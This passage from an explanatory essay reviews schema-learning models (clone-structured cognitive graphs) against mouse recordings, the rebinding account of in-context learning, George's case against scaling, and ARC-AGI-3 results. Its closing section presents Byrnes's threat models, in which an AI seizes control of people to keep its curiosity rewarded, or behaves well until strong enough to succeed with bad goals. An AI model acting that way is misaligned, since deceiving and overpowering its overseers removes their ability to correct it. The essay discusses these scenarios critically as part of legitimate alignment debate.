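Van de Maele and colleagues tested the model on 40 arrangements of the four goals, with 10,000 steps for each. One agent had learned the loop beforehand from 50,000 random steps in the first arrangement, and another learned it during the test. Both came close to the best possible reward rate. The researchers compared them with two agents that had the same map of the maze but no reusable schema. One of these had learned the goal sequences of 20 arrangements in advance, and the other had learned all 40, with 10,000 steps per arrangement.

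| Agent without schemas | Extra steps per loop, compared with the schema agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20 arrangements | About 80 | Clear difference |
| Trained on all 40 arrangements | About 12 | Not statistically significant |

The agent trained on 20 arrangements did poorly on the other 20. The agent trained on all 40 failed to settle on a solution in three of them, but on average it did about as well as the schema agents, which each used a schema from one arrangement.

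The comparison with the 20-arrangement agent is not entirely fair, because that agent did its training in advance, while the schema agents kept learning where the goals were in each new arrangement. A better control, reported in the appendix, is an agent that learns in the same way but has to relearn the loop in each arrangement. The researchers measured the first trip from D to A, as El-Gaby and colleagues had done with mice. In later arrangements, the agent that kept its schema took the shortest route, unlike the one that relearned it. This advantage appeared with $\gamma=10$ but not with $\gamma=1$ or $\gamma=3$.

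This follows from the formula. Suppose all locations start with equal counts and the agent has found A once. When it next looks for A, it chooses the right location about 2.5% of the time with $\gamma=1$, 16% with $\gamma=3$ and 99.5% with $\gamma=10$. At the lower settings, the agent may know that A comes after D and still go to the wrong location. The paper recommends a lower $\gamma$ when an agent is learning the loop and the locations together, because a high one makes it commit to early guesses. The setting that best reproduces the mice's behaviour is therefore not the best one for learning the loop.

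A harder task, ABCB, requires clones because the second and fourth goals share a location, so an agent at B has to remember whether it came from A or C. Giving the upper level two clones of each state shortened the average loop by 12 to 14 steps.

All the agents had their map of the maze from the start, which is reasonable for modelling experiments in which animals explore a maze before learning a task in it. But the researchers also built in the division into two levels, the single upper-level action, and the rule that only rewards move the task forward. The simulations test how quickly an agent can use this structure, but not how a brain would acquire it.

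### Resemblance to recorded cells

Van de Maele and colleagues also compared quantities inside their model with the cells from the ABCD task. The lower-level states behave like place cells, each active at one location. The expected closeness to the next goal rises on the way to every goal, as does the activity of some goal-progress cells. If the agent starts from a fixed well and looks ahead through its plan, the goals come in the same order in every task. This resembles the activity of cells that fire at a fixed delay from a particular step.

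The model matches the recordings only qualitatively, and in two places the match is poor. First, as the paper acknowledges, the model's goal-progress signal measures distance, while the mouse cells stretched and compressed their firing to fit routes of different lengths. The second mismatch affects the schema itself. The upper level has states for A, B, C and D that keep their meaning from task to task, but El-Gaby and colleagues looked for cells like this and did not find them. Van de Maele and colleagues point out that researchers have recorded cells in monkeys that represent goals across tasks, and suggest that the question is still open for rodents.

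Even a closer match would not show that the brain runs this algorithm. A model with a map, a plan and a distance to the goal contains many quantities that could be compared with cells, and the researchers chose which ones to compare after the recordings existed. The ABCD paper explains the same cells with a different algorithm. A stronger test would compare how the model and the mice change as they learn, as Sun and colleagues did for the hippocampus.

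The 2026 paper predicts the effects of disrupting three groups of cells. Disrupting those that track the stage of the task should stop a mouse from choosing the right next goal. Disrupting those that connect goals to places should impair its adjustment to new arrangements, and disrupting those for location should impair its route-finding. The paper also predicts that mice doing the ABCB task will have different neural activity on their two visits to B. That difference would not be evidence for clones in particular, because a cell that fires one reward after A would also respond on only one of the visits.

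### Other ways to reuse structure

The main rival to CSCGs is the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a neural network that James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and colleagues published in 2020. Whittington and Behrens also co-authored the ABCD study. They propose that the entorhinal cortex represents structure separately from sensory content, and that the hippocampus joins the two into memories of what is where. The network trains on many environments with the same kind of layout. One part learns how actions change position in that layout, and a fast memory stores each observation with the position where it occurred. In a new environment, the network reuses what it learned about positions and only has to store the new observations.

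This is close to keeping a transition tensor and learning new labels, so both models predict that mice will go straight from D to A. Hall-McMaster and colleagues designed their study to test the idea of separate codes in the entorhinal cortex, and their result fits that idea well. But a supporter of graph schemas could also accept a reusable graph in the entorhinal cortex.

The models differ more clearly on how an animal learns a new structure. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learns one gradually from many related environments, while a CSCG can learn one from a single aliased environment by separating clones. Sun and colleagues argue that the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does not explain how animals could quickly learn new hidden states. Their recordings are well suited to testing this difference, but the team did not include the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine among the networks it trained.

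The models could also make different predictions about a familiar layout in which everything looks different. In the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, hippocampal activity combines position with sensory content, so it should change while the entorhinal code for position stays the same. If the hippocampus itself rebinds an existing graph to the new sensory input, at least some of its cells should continue to represent the same positions in the graph. Recording both regions while changing every visible feature of Sun and colleagues' corridors would test this. Van de Maele and colleagues cite a rodent study in which hippocampal activity was specific to each environment while prefrontal activity generalized across them. This is evidence against rebinding within the hippocampus, but it is compatible with a schema in the frontal cortex.

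El-Gaby and colleagues propose a third possibility, structured memory buffers. Each buffer is a ring of neurons tied to one step, such as getting a reward at well 1. Taking that step starts a bump of activity that moves round the ring as the mouse collects rewards. When the bump has almost returned to its starting point, it prompts the mouse to go back to well 1. A new task starts the same rings in a different order, so the mouse can remember the whole sequence without binding abstract goals to places.

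A drug that prevents rapid changes in the connections between frontal neurons might distinguish the buffer model from rebinding. If the brain stores new bindings in those connections, the drug should make a trained mouse worse at new arrangements. If it uses buffers, neural activity alone should be enough for the mouse to handle them. The buffer model also predicts that stimulating the cells of one ring at the right moment will send a mouse to a particular place tens of seconds later. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that experiment and have already found that natural variation in these cells' activity predicts where a mouse will go, even after accounting for its previous ten trials.

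## Language models as evidence and as target

A large language model can pick up a new task from its prompt. Shown one list in which every item appears twice, it will double the items in the next list too. Researchers call this in-context learning because only the prompt changes and the model's trained weights stay fixed. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Sivaramakrishnan Swaminathan, George and four colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that it is a form of rebinding, in which a prompt is like a new room with a familiar layout. They tested the idea by training CSCGs on text, because the resulting graphs are far easier to inspect than the inside of a language model.

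### Rebinding a list

A CSCG treats text as a walk with a single action, moving to the next token (a word, number or bracket). After training, the steps of a routine such as reversing a list form a path through the graph. The team calls this path a template circuit. When the model gets a prompt, it retrieves the circuits that fit and rebinds their slots to the prompt's tokens.

Suppose a circuit for reversing three items follows the path [ 1 2 3 ] [ 3 2 1 ], where each number is a slot. Each slot has two clones, one in each list, and the clone structure makes both emit the same token. The prompt is "reverse the list" followed by [ K M P ], and the three letters are new to the model. The model uses the instruction and the brackets to find the right circuit, then binds slot 1 to K, slot 2 to M and slot 3 to P. The same bindings apply to the clones in the second list, so the rest of the path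 produces [ P M K ].

The model uses surprise to select which labels to change. At each position, it computes the probability of every token given the rest of the prompt. If it predicted a bracket and the prompt has one there, the position serves as an anchor and the label stays the same. If it predicted a different token from the one in the prompt, it relearns the label of the state responsible. The agents in the earlier room experiments relearned their whole emission matrix, but this version changes only a few rows, so the model keeps the rest of its vocabulary.

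Without an instruction, the model has to work out the task from a solved example, such as [ K M P ] [ P M K ]. The brackets fit three of its circuits equally well: reversing the list, moving every item one place forward, and moving every item one place back. (In the last two, the item at the end wraps round.) The model tries binding all three. In a simplified version with separate slots for each circuit, the results are:

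| Circuit | Slots in the second list | Tokens that each slot has to emit | Probability of the six tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3, 2, 1 | 1: K, K; 2: M, M; 3: P, P | 1 |
| Shift forward | 3, 1, 2 | 1: K, M; 2: M, K; 3: P, P | 1/16 |
| Shift back | 2, 3, 1 | 1: K, K; 2: M, P; 3: P, M | 1/16 |

A slot that must emit two different tokens can give each a probability of only 1/2, and each shift has four such cases. The example is therefore 16 times as likely under reversal as under either shift, so the model applies reversal to the next list. In the team's tests, one round of EM did almost as well as running EM to convergence.

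### Results on text

The first experiment, which needed no rebinding, used GINC, an artificial dataset in which five hidden sources, or "concepts", generate text from a shared vocabulary. The CSCG had to recognise the concept behind a prompt and predict the last token. With 50 clones per token, it was right about 97% of the time when each example was eight or ten tokens long. With examples of three tokens, which carry less information about the concept, its accuracy was between 44% and 53%. Cutting the clones to ten per token reduced accuracy on the longer examples to about 70%. The larger CSCG did slightly better than the transformers previously tested on GINC, and like them it failed on concepts absent from its training data.

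For the second experiment, Swaminathan and colleagues wrote a dataset of 13 list and matrix operations. Each operation had five differently worded instructions, with 20 demonstrations per instruction and ten solved examples per demonstration, for a total of 13,000 examples. Every list and matrix in the test prompts contained new tokens. The team varied the model's size by changing the ratio of each token's clones to the number of distinct contexts it appeared in.

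| Clones relative to contexts | Correct, given an instruction | Correct, given one solved example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% |

The largest model still had trouble with some operations. It moved the columns of a matrix correctly in only 17% of the prompts with an instruction and half of those with an example. These figures are rough, because each test had 100 prompts spread over 13 operations.

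This experiment is better evidence for rebinding than GINC because its new tokens don't indicate a topic the model already knows. The GINC results can be explained by a popular account of in-context learning, in which a model infers which familiar topic a prompt comes from and continues accordingly. When the team switched off rebinding in this experiment, the model couldn't identify the right operation even from a full solved example.

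They also compared the rise in accuracy with the "emergent" abilities that appear in language models as they grow. A CSCG needs spare clones to learn the more complicated circuits, so small models can't perform some operations at all. This is a plausible explanation of emergence, but the comparison is loose because they don't report training a transformer on the same 13 operations.

The third experiment used ordinary English. The model was given a sentence about not having found life on other "terras", a word absent from its training text, and bound the word to clones that had stood for "planets". It then used "terras" to complete a sentence about seven others going round the sun. The team show five such substitutions, enough to demonstrate the ability but not to measure its reliability.

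### From CSCGs to transformers

These experiments show that rebinding can produce in-context learning in a small model. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, learn in the same way, but the experiments do not show this.

A CSCG changes its emission matrix when it processes a prompt, while a transformer changes no weights. The team consider this difference superficial, because a transformer can use attention to draw on earlier tokens in the prompt, so it could fill slots in its temporary activity instead. They suggest that a transformer's layers contain many templates, some based on position and some on content, and that the template that best matches the prompt determines what comes next.

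This may be right, but similar behaviour is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many kinds of model would improve with size and fail on unfamiliar concepts. Other researchers have proposed that transformers carry out something like gradient descent within their activity, or rely on "induction heads", components that copy earlier patterns. A more direct test would be to look for slots inside a transformer. If it marks K as belonging to slot 1 and M to slot 2, then swapping only those marks should make K and M change places in its answer.

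The transformer in Sun and colleagues' corridor study predicted well without developing anything like clones, which is also some evidence that transformers don't need them. But it had learned only one small task, and a model trained on a huge range of text might represent such places differently.

### George's case against scaling

George's group used language models as possible evidence for schemas, but he does not think that building bigger language models is the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can. His March 2023 essay *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* begins with the Hindenburg airship disaster of 1937, which happened more than 30 years after the invention of the aeroplane.

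George compares language models to airships. According to a reader's summary on Numenta's forum, airship builders could scale up and add power without caring much about how natural flight works. In this analogy, the companies behind the largest language models are the successful zeppelin firms, and George and others working on brain-inspired methods are the Wright brothers. Brain-inspired systems perform worse for now, but George expects them to eventually overtake language models.

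The airship analogy explains how a weaker approach could stay ahead for years, but whether language models are such an approach depends on what they can learn.

George now has the money to test his alternative. In February 2026 he left Google DeepMind for the Astera Institute, a non-profit that has committed more than $1 billion to AGI research over the next decade. He leads its AI research, and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, whose exploring agent appeared earlier, leads its work on world models. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (Forbes, 2026) reports that George and Jed McCaleb, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who co-founded Astera, bonded over their doubt that scaling transformers will produce AGI. George told Forbes that philanthropy suits the work because "there are core research problems to be solved", whereas a startup has to think about its next demo and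 funding round.

McCaleb (2026) gives the fullest statement of Astera's case in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. He says current systems need massive datasets for tasks that people learn from a handful of examples. He adds that they can't learn continuously as people do or keep to a goal through a long and complicated plan, and that they generalize poorly to situations unlike their training.

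The schema papers support part of this by showing that an agent with the right kind of graph can learn very quickly, as in the grid game, although the agent there had much of the necessary structure built in. None of the papers tests whether a large language model could acquire such structure from its training, and George's prediction depends on the answer.

### Exploring unfamiliar games

The introduction to the October 2026 version of *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* still claims that people and animals can generalize to new environments after very little experience, and that this ability is "unparalleled" by current AI, which usually needs large amounts of data on the particular problem. Recent results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark make that claim hard to defend.

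*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of new, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and plan. People can solve every game. The task resembles what George's agents do in a new room, but it is harder in that nobody gives the player a collection of possible layouts or says what counts as success.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% when the test system also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. These scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap was almost as large at the highest setting (62.7% and 98.6%). Better memory fixed most of Astra's failures in the first test, which therefore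 seem to have come from losing track of its earlier reasoning.

Astra also needed few actions to learn the games. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions on each level among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

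Astra's method is directly relevant to George's argument because it shows that a language model can build an explicit model of an unfamiliar environment and plan with it. Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate test, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. The model was in notes and code, though, and may not resemble a reusable graph inside the network.

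Scores rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Other recent models remained far behind. A model DeepSeek released in October scored 5.81%, despite getting 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which used static puzzles.

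ARC-AGI-3 has limits as a test of George's view. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI. The action count also leaves out what the model learned in training, as it did for the neural network in the grid game. George could still argue that brains learn far more from far less, and the costs support him. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimated that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

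Efficiency is a good reason to look for other methods, but a weaker reason to expect language models to stall, because companies can keep paying for an inefficient method that works. George's analogy between language models and airships depends on another method, the aeroplane, overtaking them, and language models are still improving.

### Giving a brain-like system its goals

If a brain-inspired method does overtake language models, someone will have to decide what goals to give it. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, agrees with George that language models are probably the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI, and that the brain's cortex may run one broadly uniform learning algorithm that would be the right kind. But he thinks researchers should solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, before they work out how the brain learns its model of the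 world.

An agent can use a learned graph to find its way from one place to another, but the graph doesn't determine which places are worth reaching. In the experiments on schemas, the researchers supplied the goals, and even Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' exploring agent needed a reward for new information.

Byrnes expects people to give AGI goals as well, because they will want it to do science or run companies, and both require it to plan and learn by trial and error. He sees no reason for kindness to develop by itself. A system that learns from reward would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Even a harmless-sounding goal like curiosity could lead to trouble, because the AI might realise that people could stop giving it interesting things to do, and try to gain control over them to prevent that.

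Byrnes argues that people's basic drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie outside the cortex. He therefore expects research on the cortex to make powerful AI easier to build while doing almost nothing to make its goals safe. The first part of his argument clearly applies to CSCGs, whose graphs contain no preferences, but the second part may be too strong. If people can read the graph an agent plans on, they have a better chance of seeing where it is heading and stopping it if its goal is bad. They would still have to know how to give it a good goal.

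George is more relaxed about the risks. In an interview on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, he said he was building AI to serve humanity and did not want to make people obsolete. He expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt. At a conference in Kochi in October 2023, he urged people to be "very optimistic about AI" (Onmanorama, 2023).

Byrnes replies that gradual progress may not give much warning. Few people will pay attention to a brain-inspired method while it performs worse than language models. Once it performs better, companies can quickly run it on the chips and software they already have. He thinks the time between the first obvious problems and an AI that people can't control could be a couple of years or even no time at all. A capable AI with bad goals would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so early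 problems might not reveal the serious one.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat support his worry about speed. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9, 2026. GPT-6 came out less than eight weeks later, and even the lower of its two scores was eight times as high. Benchmarks are a poor guide to danger, but a society that planned to adapt to each new ability as it appeared would have had very little time to adapt to this one.

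Astera presents its research as a way to make AI safer. McCaleb says the safety and alignment problems of current systems are unsolved, and that researchers don't know how to keep an AI's goals in line with human values when circumstances change. He hopes systems based on the brain will be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", and told Forbes that people would have a better chance of understanding them. George hopes they will be easier to control.

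But a system that thinks like a person could still have bad aims, as people sometimes do. Forbes reports that McCaleb lists motivation among the things transformers lack, so Astera may well try to build it. Astera also plans to publish its research openly because it believes progress on AGI should be spread across the field. Open publication would let more people look for safety problems, but if Byrnes is right about the order of the work, it would also give everyone the learning method before anyone knew how to choose its goals.
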